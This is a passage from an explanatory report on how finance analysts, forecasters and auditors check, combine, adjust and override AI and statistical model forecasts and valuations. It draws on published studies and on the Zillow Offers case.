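| Kimbrough and colleagues | Brokers' AI | The broker's level of AI integration | Higher |
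| Bertomeu and co-authors | ChatGPT | Use before the Italian ban | Higher, since it fell during the ban |

Much of the disagreement could come from researchers making comparisons at different levels. Suppose a bank's AI programme raises the accuracy of all its analysts by 0.30, but reports citing FactSet then lose 0.157. Those reports are still 0.143 more accurate than they would have been without AI. A comparison between banks would correctly show a gain, while Xue and colleagues' method would correctly show only the loss, because they adjust for everything that affects a whole broker in a given year.

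A bank that hires AI specialists may also train its analysts and adapt the tool to their work, while an analyst with a FactSet subscription may get a new feature without instructions. But banks that invest in AI are probably also richer and better run, which may explain some of their advantage in accuracy.

The Italian result is harder to reconcile with Xue and colleagues' because both concern generative AI and individual analysts. One possible reason for the difference is that losing a tool doesn't simply undo the effects of gaining it. Analysts who had organised their work around ChatGPT had to change their routine overnight, which alone could have made their forecasts worse for a month. The analysts may also have used the tools for different jobs. Using ChatGPT to shorten a long document reduces how much an analyst has to read, while using Mercury to find more charts and comparisons increases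 it. Nobody has tested this directly.

The findings on busy analysts come closest to contradicting each other. Kimbrough and colleagues found that AI reduced the harm from decision fatigue, but Xue and colleagues found the largest loss on days when analysts revised several forecasts. Differences between tools could explain both findings, since a tool that takes over routine calculations could save an analyst's energy on a busy day, while one that adds five sources to every report could drain it. A flaw in either study could also explain the difference.

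Heavier workloads could also reduce the benefits that Shanthikumar and Yoo found. In their study, banks that invested in AI expanded their coverage to new companies and industries. If a bank does this by giving each analyst more companies, it moves its analysts into the group that lost the most accuracy in the FactSet study.

The market results also differ. According to Kimbrough and colleagues, forecast revisions from analysts at brokers with more AI were more informative to investors. Unusual trading in response to reports citing FactSet fell after the launch, by about 21% of the average. Trading volume is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because investors can also trade heavily when a confusing report makes them disagree.

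### What forecast records can't show

None of these studies observed anyone checking AI output. They measured accuracy by comparing forecasts with companies' earnings, which doesn't directly show what analysts did with the AI output before issuing a forecast. Like the accountants' software records, the data can't distinguish an analyst who opened every source but couldn't decide how to weigh them from one who opened none and accepted the AI's conclusion.

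An analyst overloaded by the evidence needs fewer or better organised sources, while one who skips the checks because of automation bias needs to open the sources. Xue and colleagues' inference about attention fits both cases, since a busy analyst is more likely to struggle with the evidence and to skip the checks. Automation bias would therefore produce much the same pattern as overload.

Their other tests don't settle this question. An analyst may spend only five minutes checking a report that appears ten days after an earnings announcement, so the timing of reports is a poor measure of haste. The test of signal quality measured whether signals predicted the change in earnings, and a signal can help predict that change even if its number is wrong. For example, if last year's profit margin was 10% and the new filing shows 12%, but an AI tool gives 14%, the report will correctly show that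 margins improved, but its earnings forecast will probably be too high.

Surveys, by contrast, measure effort but not accuracy. Finance leaders told Datarails that checking took 26% of their week, but nobody compared their answers with the accuracy of their forecasts. A better study would record which sources an analyst opened, how long they spent on each and which figures they changed, then compare those records with the forecast errors.

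### Making the checking fit the time available

Firms can reduce the number of forecasts an analyst revises in one day without waiting for that study. They can't choose when companies report, but they can decide which revisions need to come out immediately. If five companies report on Tuesday, an analyst might revise the forecasts for the two with surprising results that day and the other three on Wednesday. In the FactSet study, reports issued within three days of an announcement were more accurate than later ones. A one-day delay stays within that window, but a long delay could reduce accuracy more than the lighter workload improves it.

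Analysts can also share the work, since large teams had no detectable loss of accuracy. A colleague can check the sources for one company while the analyst works on another. The evidence for limiting revisions or adding people is only suggestive, because the differences for busy days and team size were both borderline. But neither change requires new software, and a firm can try them for one earnings season and compare the forecast errors.

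Links to sources are useful if they make checking quick. An analyst can confirm a revenue figure in seconds if the link opens a filing at the right table, but the check may take several minutes if it opens the first page of a 200-page document. Links aren't enough on their own, since accuracy fell in the reports citing FactSet even though Mercury had audit trails for its answers. The analysts may not have opened the trails, or they may have confirmed each fact and still combined the facts badly. A firm that records which links people open can at least tell these two problems apart.

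Ranking conflicting signals helps with the second problem. Xue and colleagues recommend tools that reconcile conflicting evidence, though they didn't test any. An analyst can start by listing how much each signal would change earnings per share. For example, an AI draft might give nine reasons for higher earnings, worth $0.02 each, and one reason for lower earnings, a lost contract worth $0.30. The nine positive signals add up to only $0.18, so together the ten signals suggest that earnings will fall by $0.12 per share, even though most of them are positive.

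These amounts are estimates, and an AI tool that supplies them can get them wrong, but the analyst doesn't need to check all ten with equal care. The analyst should open the contract first, because the forecast changes by $0.30 if the AI misread it and the customer is actually renewing. If one of the small amounts is off by half, the forecast moves by only a cent.

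## Combining, adjusting or overriding a model's forecast

After confirming in the source that a customer has cancelled a contract, an analyst still has to decide what to do with the AI's forecast. They can keep it, average it with their own estimate, adjust it, or replace it. Researchers have studied these choices by combining human and machine forecasts, and by collecting the changes that companies' staff made to a model's forecasts in their ordinary work. The results vary a lot, largely because some of these people had information the model lacked, while others mistakenly believed they did.

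### An AI analyst that competed with people

In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained an "AI analyst", a machine-learning model but not an LLM, to forecast share prices twelve months ahead, as sell-side analysts do when they publish a target price. They chose share prices over earnings because managers have some control over the earnings they report.

Whenever a human analyst issued a target price, the AI forecast the same share price from information that was public by then. According to a 2022 draft of the paper, that information included company accounts, past returns, industry conditions, economic data and the tone of company filings. Cao and colleagues deliberately left out analysts' forecasts. The model learned from the previous three years of data, or from a longer period if those years included a falling market.

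The AI combined a neural network with two methods that build many decision trees. Its forecasts were less accurate than the analysts' 44% of the time, compared with about 47% for each of the three methods alone and 76% for a basic regression.

Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024) reports that, in the published version of the study, the AI did better than the analysts in 54.5% of forecasts from 2001 to 2018. The figure was 53.7% in an earlier post by Cao, Wang and Yang, which covered a shorter period, and 55.9% in the 2022 draft. All three leads are narrow, and a win rate doesn't measure how much closer the better forecast was.

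The researchers also "kept training and improving the model until" they were confident it could beat analysts as a group. Their result is good evidence that a model can do this, but a firm that buys a different model can't assume it will beat the firm's own analysts.

Part of the AI's lead came from the analysts' optimism. In the draft, the median target price was 8% too high, while the AI's forecasts had no average bias. When Cao and colleagues used machine learning to predict and remove each analyst's bias, the analysts' win rate rose from 44.2% to 48.2%, closing 69% of the gap to 50%. The correction helped less in the published figures, as reported by Maryland Smith Research, where the win rate rose from 45.5% to 46.5%, closing only about 22% of the gap. Correcting a known bias is still worthwhile, but a firm's analysts may remain behind the model afterwards.

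### Where the analysts did better

The analysts were more likely to beat the AI's forecasts for small companies, shares that trade rarely and companies with many intangible assets, such as research and staff expertise. Accounts show little of the value of research, and an analyst who knows the industry may have a better idea of it. The AI was more likely to beat the analysts on companies that had issued many news filings, where the difficulty is reading everything.

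Analysts also had an advantage when a company had a lot of debt or faced fast-changing competition. In IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), Cao and colleagues explain that a model can't learn effectively from rare events such as financial distress or an industry recession. An analyst can read a loan agreement and work out what happens if the company breaches it, even if no similar company has done so in the past three years.

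The results differ for earnings forecasts. *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* (Ye, 2025) compared analysts with machine-learning models in 47 stock markets from 1985 to 2024. For earnings up to a year ahead, the models improved faster than the analysts but didn't overtake them. This is plausible because an analyst in regular contact with a company may learn a good deal about its next results but much less about what investors will pay for its shares in twelve months.

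Ye also found that analysts did relatively better in countries with richer and more transparent information. This seems to conflict with the AI's advantage on companies with many filings, although a country's transparency is different from how much a company files. The finding may also be unstable, since Ye's earlier draft, *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms* (2025), reports that machines did better where information was rich. Both papers are preliminary.

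The earlier draft reports that, across more than 200 economic shocks, analysts' short-term earnings forecasts beat the machine's at the start of a shock, when analysts had information that wasn't yet in the data. Their advantage then shrank as bias and random error grew. In 2020, for example, analysts did better early in the pandemic, but the machine overtook them once they had become too pessimistic. An analyst's override from the first week of a crisis may therefore need removing a few months later.

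### What the combined forecast added

Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the machine-learning model's inputs. According to IR Impact, the combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts, compared with 54.5% for the AI alone. It also beat the AI-only model in 54.8% of cases, according to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect. The analysts' forecasts must therefore have contained useful information that the AI lacked, even though they were less accurate overall.

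The researchers computed this combination themselves and didn't show the analysts the AI's forecasts, so the study didn't observe how analysts check a machine's work. The model calculated the weight for each analyst's forecast from a very large number of past cases, which a person can't do. The German bankers who saw an AI's loan ratings changed about as many correct recommendations to wrong ones as they corrected, so people don't necessarily find the right mix of their own judgment and the AI's by themselves.

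The best-known result is about extreme errors, which Cao and colleagues define as errors larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. Maryland Smith Research reports that the combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. The combined model also made extreme errors of its own, so the total number fell by less than these percentages.

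The 2022 draft reports lower rates, with the combined model avoiding 76.3% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32.2% of the AI's, and gives enough detail to count the errors. Out of 1,000 forecasts, the analysts made about 108 extreme errors and the AI about 124, including 25 cases in which both did. The AI alone therefore avoided 83 of the analysts' 108 extreme errors, or 77%, about as many as the combined model did. The combined model kept most of the AI's extreme errors and added about ten in cases where neither the analyst nor the AI had made one, for a total of roughly 99.

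That is a fifth fewer than the AI's and about 8% fewer than the analysts'. The improvement is worthwhile, and the published model may do somewhat better, but a firm that combines forecasts should still expect some very bad ones.

The study also examined what happened when data companies began selling information that needs machine learning to process, such as satellite images of shops' car parks. Analysts covering the affected companies improved relative to the AI, but the improvement was significant only for those whose brokers had hired more AI staff. Cao and colleagues inferred that these analysts used the new data, but didn't observe them using it. If the inference is right, the analysts gained from having new information and colleagues who could process it, rather than from adjusting or overriding a finished forecast.

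### Why the errors have to differ

Averaging two forecasts helps when their errors partly cancel. If the model is 10 cents too high and the analyst is 6 cents too low, the average is only 2 cents too high. If both are too high, the errors don't cancel and the average is also too high.

Suppose that a model and an analyst both forecast earnings per share, and that both are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. The model's errors have a standard deviation (σ_M) of 10 cents and the analyst's (σ_H) of 12 cents. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The combined forecast puts a weight w on the model and 1 − w on the analyst. Its error has this variance, the square of the standard deviation:

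**variance = w²σ_M² + (1 − w)²σ_H² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Mσ_H**

The weight that makes the variance as small as possible is:

**best weight on the model = (σ_H² − ρσ_Mσ_H) ÷ (σ_M² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Mσ_H)**

With a correlation of 0.3, the best weight on the model is (144 − 36) ÷ (100 + 144 − 72), or about 63%. Putting that weight into the first formula gives a variance of 76 and a standard deviation of about 8.7 cents. The mix is more accurate than the model alone, even though the analyst is less accurate than the model.

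| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the model | Standard deviation with the best weight | Standard deviation with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 7.7 cents | 7.8 cents |
| 0.3 | 63% | 8.7 cents | 8.9 cents |
| 0.8 | 92% | 10.0 cents | 10.4 cents |

At a correlation of 0.8, the best mix gives the model's forecast 92% of the weight and has almost the same error as the model alone. A simple average of the model's and the analyst's forecasts has a larger error than the model alone.

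A correlation that high can arise when the analyst has anchored on the model's number. If someone took the model's forecast and added random changes with a standard deviation of 6.6 cents, their errors would have a standard deviation of 12 cents and a correlation of 0.83 with the model's errors. The best weight on their forecast would be zero, because it would contain the model's errors plus some noise. The analyst in the last row of the table is only slightly more useful.

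An analyst can also become more accurate by moving sensibly towards the model, which would bring their own standard deviation below 12. But the firm shouldn't then average the analyst's figure with the model's as if the two were independent, because that would count the model twice.

To estimate the weight, a firm needs past errors for both forecasts, and the analyst must have made their forecast before seeing the model's. A few quarters of results will give only a rough estimate of the correlation between the errors. This matters less if the forecasts were made independently, since equal weights add only 0.2 cents of error at a correlation of 0.3.

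The firm should subtract the analyst's usual bias from their forecast before combining it with the model's, because averaging doesn't remove bias. If the analyst's forecasts are 8 cents too high on average and have a weight of 37%, that bias will raise the combined forecast by about 3 cents on average.

### Changes to sales forecasts in four companies

In most companies, someone looks at the model's forecast and changes it, without calculating how much weight to give it. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. The forecasts came from simple statistical software, not AI, and people used them to plan supplies rather than to value companies. But adjusting them resembles what an FP&A team does when it revises a revenue forecast.

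The companies were a retailer and manufacturers of medicines, food and household products. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study, describes how marketing, sales and production staff at each company met to look at the software's forecasts, discuss matters such as planned promotions and the weather, and agree on a final figure. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, depending on the company, and the retailer changed 8% or 14%, depending on the product group.

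In three of the four companies, the changes made forecasts more accurate on average. The 2006 figures below show how much the effect on accuracy depended on the direction of the change. Each error is a percentage of actual sales, and the mean excludes the most extreme cases.

| Change | Median error, before and after | Mean error, before and after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
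| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% | 21% |

Downward changes improved accuracy on every measure. Upward changes at the manufacturers improved the typical forecast, but a minority were so large and so wrong that the mean error rose by a third. The retailer's staff did no better than chance when they raised a forecast, and their upward changes roughly doubled the error.

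The percentages exaggerate the contrast between upward and downward changes a little, because a forecast can be too high by 300% of actual sales but can't be too low by more than 100%. This doesn't affect the last column, where upward changes also did worse.

Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism. People who plan a promotion expect it to work and tend to raise the forecast too far. After bad news, they tend to cut the forecast too little, but a cut that is too small still brings it closer to actual sales. Timing doesn't seem to explain the mistakes. If sales staff had only expected a promotion's effect a month too early, their next change should usually have been right, but at the manufacturers, a third of the changes that followed a wrong-direction change were also in the wrong direction.

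An improvement over a weak model is poor evidence that people would improve on a strong one. When the retailer's staff lowered the software's forecasts, the median error fell from 25.0% to 20.9%, but the simple rule of repeating last week's sales would have given 14.7%. At the manufacturers, the changed forecasts had a lower median error than both the software's forecasts and the simple rule, so staff there probably did have useful information.

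### Small changes and automatic corrections

The larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, and the smaller ones often reduced it. In the 2006 version, 74% of the manufacturers' larger upward changes were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. The researchers attribute this to people making large changes only when they trust their information, and small ones when they vaguely feel that the software is wrong.

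Fildes and colleagues tested a ban on small changes by cancelling the smaller half of the changes in later data, and it didn't help. For the manufacturers' downward changes, the mean error rose from 29.8% to 36.0%, because many of the small cuts had been in the right direction but hadn't gone far enough. For upward changes, the ban left in place the large ones, which caused the worst errors. Small changes may still be a poor use of a meeting's time.

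The researchers also tried halving every change, which is the same as averaging the final figure with the software's. This lowered the mean error of the manufacturers' upward changes from 42.5% to 38.1%, though the software's own forecast had an even lower error of 32.3%. For their downward changes, halving raised the mean error from 29.8% to 49.3%. Halving only made each change smaller, which reduces error when people overreact and increases it when they react too little. It didn't combine two independent forecasts, because the staff had seen the software's number before choosing theirs.

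The most successful correction used past data to estimate how much weight to give each company's changes, with separate estimates for upward and downward changes. It cut the mean error of the retailer's upward changes from 47.7% to 27.4%. But Fildes and colleagues warn that people may put less effort into their estimates if a formula revises them, or exaggerate a change because they expect the formula to shrink it.

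### Overrides at car-parts retailers

Overriding a model can affect profit as well as accuracy. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested how overrides affected profit at a retailer of replacement car parts, which let its merchants overrule a data-driven decision tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining products.

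This fits the idea that people help most where data are scarce. A part for a new car has little sales history, while a mature part has years of it. To improve on the tool by overriding it on a mature part, a merchant would need to know about something unusual, and most of the time nothing unusual is happening.

In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, four accounting researchers report similar findings from their own study of a car-parts retailer. Neither account names the company, so the two studies may not be independent. The retailer sells nearly half a million different parts, but an average shop has room for about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each shop should stock, and a handful of managers can override it.

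In the product category the researchers studied, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. They made the right decision in 53% of all cases, failed to step in where they could have helped in about 10%, and overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have in 38%. So only about 10 of every 48 overrides were right. If the model was correct in all of those 38% of cases, managers who accepted every recommendation would have been right about 81% of the time. The true figure may be lower, since some overrides could have replaced one wrong answer with another, but it would have to be much lower for this much overriding to be worthwhile.

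The researchers nevertheless emphasise that managers added value with new products and with products whose demand was hard to predict. Managers were also somewhat more likely to intervene on these products. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which is a small difference if overrides tend to help with new parts and hurt with old ones. The managers had some sense of where the model was weak, but they also overrode it very often where it was strong.

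A finance team could look for the same pattern in its own AI forecasts. A newly acquired business with three quarters of accounts is more like the new part, and rent on existing leases is more like the old one. An analyst who changes the rent forecast should be able to identify the lease that justifies the change.

### Incentives to change a forecast

Some changes are wrong because the person making them wants a particular number. At the retailer in FM magazine's article, some shops were company-owned and others were run by independent owners. Managers said the independent owners worried more about cash and suspected that the model was a way to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both kinds of shop, but their overrides removed a recommended product 37% of the time for independent shops, compared with 7% for company-owned ones. These removals often meant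 that a shop didn't stock a part that would have sold.

A firm that counted only the number of overrides would have noticed nothing here. The direction of the overrides gave the pressure away.

In Fildes and colleagues' study, forecasters at all four companies said they aimed for accuracy, but the medicine maker preferred forecasts that were too high. The retailer's staff often entered the amount they wanted in stock instead of the amount they expected to sell, which probably explains much of their upward bias. Ordering extra stock can be sensible if running out is expensive, but the extra units should be added to the order, not the forecast. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether the forecast was bad or the safety margin was large.

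Budgets have the same problem. A sales director has a reason to lower the AI's figure if their bonus depends on beating the forecast, and to raise it if they want money for new staff. In an earlier study by Fildes, 92% of forecasters at a multinational company thought internal politics influenced their forecasts. An FP&A team can reduce the temptation by keeping three separate figures: what it expects to happen, what it wants the sales team to achieve, and how much it will spend.

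Research cited in the 2022 draft by Cao and colleagues shows that sell-side analysts may publish favourable forecasts to please their bank's corporate clients or to keep their access to a company's managers. An analyst with these incentives could raise an unbiased AI forecast and call the change expert judgment. The firm would then lose one of the model's main advantages, which is that these incentives don't affect it.

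### Putting a size on new information

Even an honest analyst with real private information has to estimate how much it should change the forecast. Fildes and colleagues found that none of the four companies estimated the effect of each piece of information separately. People at a forecasting meeting might hear about a promotion from marketing and a large expected order from sales, and raise the forecast for both, even though the promotion caused the order. The companies also treated every promotion as unique instead of looking up the effects of similar ones.

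Suppose an AI system forecasts revenue of $100 million, and the sales manager tells the analyst that a customer worth $8 million will probably leave. If the analyst puts the chance at 60%, the expected loss is $4.8 million and the forecast becomes $95.2 million. If the firm's records show that only three of ten customers who made similar threats left, 30% would be a better starting point, and the cut would be $2.4 million.

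The analyst also has to check that the model hasn't already allowed for the loss. The software in Fildes and colleagues' study used only past sales, so this was fairly easy. An LLM's forecast may already reflect a news story about the customer, and cutting it again would count the loss twice. The analyst can look for the customer in the AI's sources and assumptions or, if the firm's rules allow sharing the information with the system, run the forecast with and without it. If the customer decides to stay, the analyst should add the $4.8 million back, which is easy to forget when the change is recorded only as part of a total.

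## Reviewing a valuation before signing it off

Reviewers can later compare an adjusted revenue forecast with actual revenue, but they may never get a result that shows whether a valuation was right. Even a sale price is a weak test, because it also reflects the buyer's plans, the bargaining and events since the valuation date. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether to sign based on little more than the data, the assumptions and the arithmetic.

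### Two assumptions that carry most of the value

The simplest DCF assumes that cash flow grows at the same rate forever:

**value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)**

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and taking the risk. With a cash flow of 100, a discount rate of 9% and growth of 3%, the value is 100 ÷ (0.09 − 0.03), or about 1,667. With growth of 4%, it is 100 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04), or 2,000, which is 20% more. An AI would have to put the cash flow at 120 instead of 100 to raise the value by the same amount, and a reviewer is much more likely to notice that change.

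| Discount rate | Growth of 2% | Growth of 3% | Growth of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1,667 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 9% | 1,429 | 1,667 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1,250 | 1,429 | 1,667 |

In a constant-growth valuation, if the correct discount rate is 9% and the correct growth rate is 3%, an AI that uses 8% and 4% overstates the value by half, although neither rate looks odd on its own.

Waiting to see whether the forecasts come true doesn't help much either. With a 9% discount rate and 3% growth, about 57% of the value comes from cash flows more than ten years away, so even a decade of perfect forecasts would confirm less than half of it.

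Growth also requires reinvestment, which the formula doesn't show. Suppose the company earns 133 and reinvests a quarter of that at a 12% return. It grows by 3% a year and has 100 left as cash flow. To grow by 4% at the same return, it must reinvest a third, which leaves only 89. The value is then 89 ÷ 0.05, or about 1,780, which is 7% more than before. An AI draft that raises the growth rate but leaves the cash flow at 100 omits the extra reinvestment and shows a 20% increase instead.

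### An order for the checks

The reviewer checks the source data first, because every later check depends on them. This means confirming that the accounts are for the right company and period, and in the right currency and units, and then looking for one-off items. If 15 of the 100 in cash flow came from selling a warehouse, the continuing cash flow is 85 and the value drops from 1,667 to 1,417.

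The reviewer should next check the comparable companies, whose prices help to set or test the value. An AI can pick a peer because its description resembles that of the company being valued, even if the two make money differently. One bad choice matters a lot in a short list. If five peers trade at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 24 times their profit, the average is 14 and the median is 12. The reviewer should ask why the fifth company was included before debating whether to use the average or the median.

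The reviewer checks the cash flows by comparing projected margins and investment with the company's history and asking what would have to happen for the projections to come true. If projected sales double without a new factory, for example, the reviewer needs an explanation.

The discount rate and terminal growth rate (the growth assumed after the detailed forecast ends) deserve the most time. If the cash flows include inflation, the discount rate must include it too. A company that grows by 4% forever in an economy that grows by 3% would eventually be larger than the economy. Professionals disagree about discount rates even when they have the same accounts, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, and the reviewer should see the valuation at both ends.

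A reviewer can test the formulas by changing an input. If raising growth from 3% to 4% in the simple model above doesn't move the value to 2,000, the model contains a typed-in number where a formula should be. Another common mistake is to grow the first cash flow twice, which gives 103 ÷ 0.06, or 1,717. That error is only 3%, too small for anyone to spot by looking at the answer.

Last, the reviewer compares the result with market evidence. A value of 1,667 is 16.7 times next year's cash flow. If similar businesses sell for 12 to 14 times, the difference needs explaining. The reviewer can also work out the growth rate that a market price implies. At a market value of 1,400 and a discount rate of 9%, investors are assuming growth of about 1.9%. This check is weaker if the AI could look up the share price, since it may have picked assumptions that produce a value close to that price.

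### Auditors who gave AI evidence less weight

An auditor reviewing management's valuation may receive a different figure from the audit firm's specialists, and then has to decide how large a correction to propose. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found that auditors proposed smaller corrections when the contradictory evidence came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist, particularly when management had used relatively objective inputs.

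*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 working-paper version, describes the design in detail, though its figures may differ from those in the published article. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. They audited a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount set aside for loans it may not recover. The allowance depended on the value of the property securing the loans, and many of the appraisals were out of date.

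The audit firm had looked at three property price indices to update the appraisals. Management had used only the two most aggressive, which made the property look more valuable and the allowance smaller. The audit firm calculated that the bank's earnings were $28 million too high. Some auditors read that this evidence came from the firm's valuation specialists, and others read that it came from its AI system. The reports and the wording about their accuracy and reliability were identical.

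The researchers also varied how management had reached its figure. In one version, management applied detailed market data uniformly, and in the other it relied on the judgment of loan officers and credit analysts.

| Management's process | Average correction, human specialist | Average correction, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Structured, based on market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Less structured, based on staff judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

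Only the gap in the first row is statistically significant. In that row, the same evidence led to a 43% smaller correction when it came from the AI.

The AI's evidence was no worse than the specialist's, so there was no reason in the case to give it less weight. Too little trust in the AI is a more likely mistake than too much trust in the human specialist, because management's choice of indices was a fairly plain sign of bias. If the firm's figures were right, the average correction in the AI group would leave earnings overstated by $16.8 million, compared with $8.2 million in the human group.

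An auditor who discounts an AI's valuation usually ends up closer to management's figure, which management has its own reasons to prefer. The auditor may then approve a wrong valuation while believing they are exercising professional scepticism.

Management's structured process was no less open to bias than the looser one, because changing one price index changes the value of the property securing every loan. The auditors still rated the structured evidence as better, regardless of which source contradicted it. That higher rating was associated with significantly smaller corrections only when the opposing evidence came from the AI. The two groups of auditors therefore seem to have judged management's evidence similarly but used it differently.

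The result has some weaknesses. The researchers dropped 29 people who had misremembered the source of the evidence or management's method. With all 199 responses included, the combined effect of source and structure is no longer significant, even on a one-tailed test. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so some of their caution may have been a reaction to its novelty. They were more worried about the AI's expertise than the specialist's and thought management would be harder to persuade with AI evidence, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for each of these beliefs.

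### Whether clients resist AI evidence

The auditors may be wrong to worry about persuading management. *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) describes an experiment by Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie with 115 financial executives, most of them chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. The executives valued a fictional company's patent after seeing an auditor's estimate. The estimate came from either a person or the audit firm's AI.

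The researchers told some executives that their fictional company used AI for its financial reporting. Those executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from AI, a difference of about $1.05 million in the patent's value. When the company didn't use AI, executives found the two sources about equally reasonable. Auditors who soften a correction because they expect the client to reject a figure from AI may therefore be making an unnecessary concession.

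### Why auditors discount AI, and what changes it

Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, suggest that some auditors discount AI because it threatens their standing as experts. Their participants were highly experienced auditors who ranked problem solving among their strongest skills and data analytics among their weakest. Some wrote about a strong skill and others about a weak one. All of them then assessed a discount rate that management had proposed for a valuation. In every version of the case, a valuation specialist pointed out that the rate was too aggressive, but the specialist had relied heavily on AI in some versions and lightly in others.

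In *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026), auditors who had written about a weak skill were more likely to discount advice that relied heavily on AI, and they thought the specialist was less competent. The discounting disappeared among auditors who had written about a strong skill. A second experiment added a neutral group who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did.

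Peecher and colleagues treat the writing exercise as a promising remedy, and in their experiments it was one, because the specialist was right. The experiments don't show what happens when advice that relies on AI is wrong. If writing about their strengths for a few minutes makes auditors more open to all AI advice, they would reject sound advice less often but accept bad advice more often.

How the AI is described also matters. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, gave 100 auditors, averaging 7.5 years' experience, a DCF valuation of an oil-drilling patent. Their firm's system forecast slower revenue growth than management did, a difference worth $10.5 million. The case described the system as either a learning algorithm that adapts or a static one. It also varied whether natural gas prices, a key guide to the patent's revenue, looked fairly predictable or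 very uncertain.

When gas prices were uncertain, auditors proposed an average correction of $6.59 million with the learning algorithm and $4.97 million with the static one. When prices were predictable, corrections were larger with the static algorithm, but the difference was not significant. The difference under uncertain prices was borderline (p = 0.06, one-tailed), but a second experiment with 145 business graduates recruited online found the same pattern. These participants made their own estimate before seeing the system's figure, which was 20% lower.

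Preferring the learning algorithm under uncertainty will sometimes be sensible, but the auditors had no information in the case about whether either algorithm had been more accurate. Gies Business (2025), the business school where Ulla works, advises firms that how they describe a system's capabilities can change how far people rely on it. A supplier might therefore increase reliance on its system by calling it "adaptive", even if its valuations are no better.

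Describing a tool as sophisticated can also make reviewers more likely to favour a conclusion that somebody senior already wants. In a study reported in Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, 84 auditors reviewed the value of a business unit in a case with planted errors that made the value too high. Some of the auditors learned that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too sceptical. These auditors leaned further towards the partner's preference if they believed their analytics tool was more sophisticated than others on the market. The effect didn't appear when the tool was described as less sophisticated.

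Regulators also worry about the opposite tendency. *Algorithms, Audits, and the Auditor*, a speech from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, warns auditors about favouring automated output even when other information contradicts it. Both warnings can be right, because an auditor who accepts AI output that contradicts the client faces more work and an argument, but can finish the review sooner by accepting output that agrees with the client.

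Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence specificity and auditors heuristic responses to human and non human specialists*, propose that auditors are likely to use the human or non-human source as a shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking the evidence through. A firm could temporarily remove this shortcut by showing the reviewer both valuations and the reasons for each, and asking for a provisional correction before revealing the sources. The reviewer still needs to know the sources before signing, since a system's track record is legitimate evidence. But the reviewer would need to explain in writing any change made after learning them.

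In the experiments by Commerford, Ulla and their colleagues, participants read about the AI in the case materials and did not work with a real system over a season of audits. Generative AI may well have different effects, because it can also do part of the auditor's own work. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments on this. They predict that automating work with generative AI will lower auditors' motivation, which will in turn lower the quality of their judgment on the next task.

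### Zillow Offers

Zillow Offers is a well-known failure of model-based valuation in which the valuer spent its own money. Zillow, a US property website, started the business in 2018 to buy homes directly from their owners, renovate them and resell them. It had to estimate what each home would sell for after renovation, and a high estimate led to a high purchase price.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff (Zillow, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had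 yet to buy.

Those figures are well documented, but the causes are less settled. Zillow said that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than it had expected, and that a larger business would make its earnings and balance sheet too volatile. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* describes the problem as forecasting prices more than six months ahead. A good estimate of a house's value today can still be a bad guide to its price after a renovation and a slow sale.

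Limited capacity also played some part. Fortune (2021) reports that the company had paused its purchases two weeks earlier, blaming a shortage of labour to fix up the homes. In its results, the company also blamed low revenue on limits on renovation and resale. Slow repairs would make the forecasting problem worse, because each home stays exposed to the market for longer.

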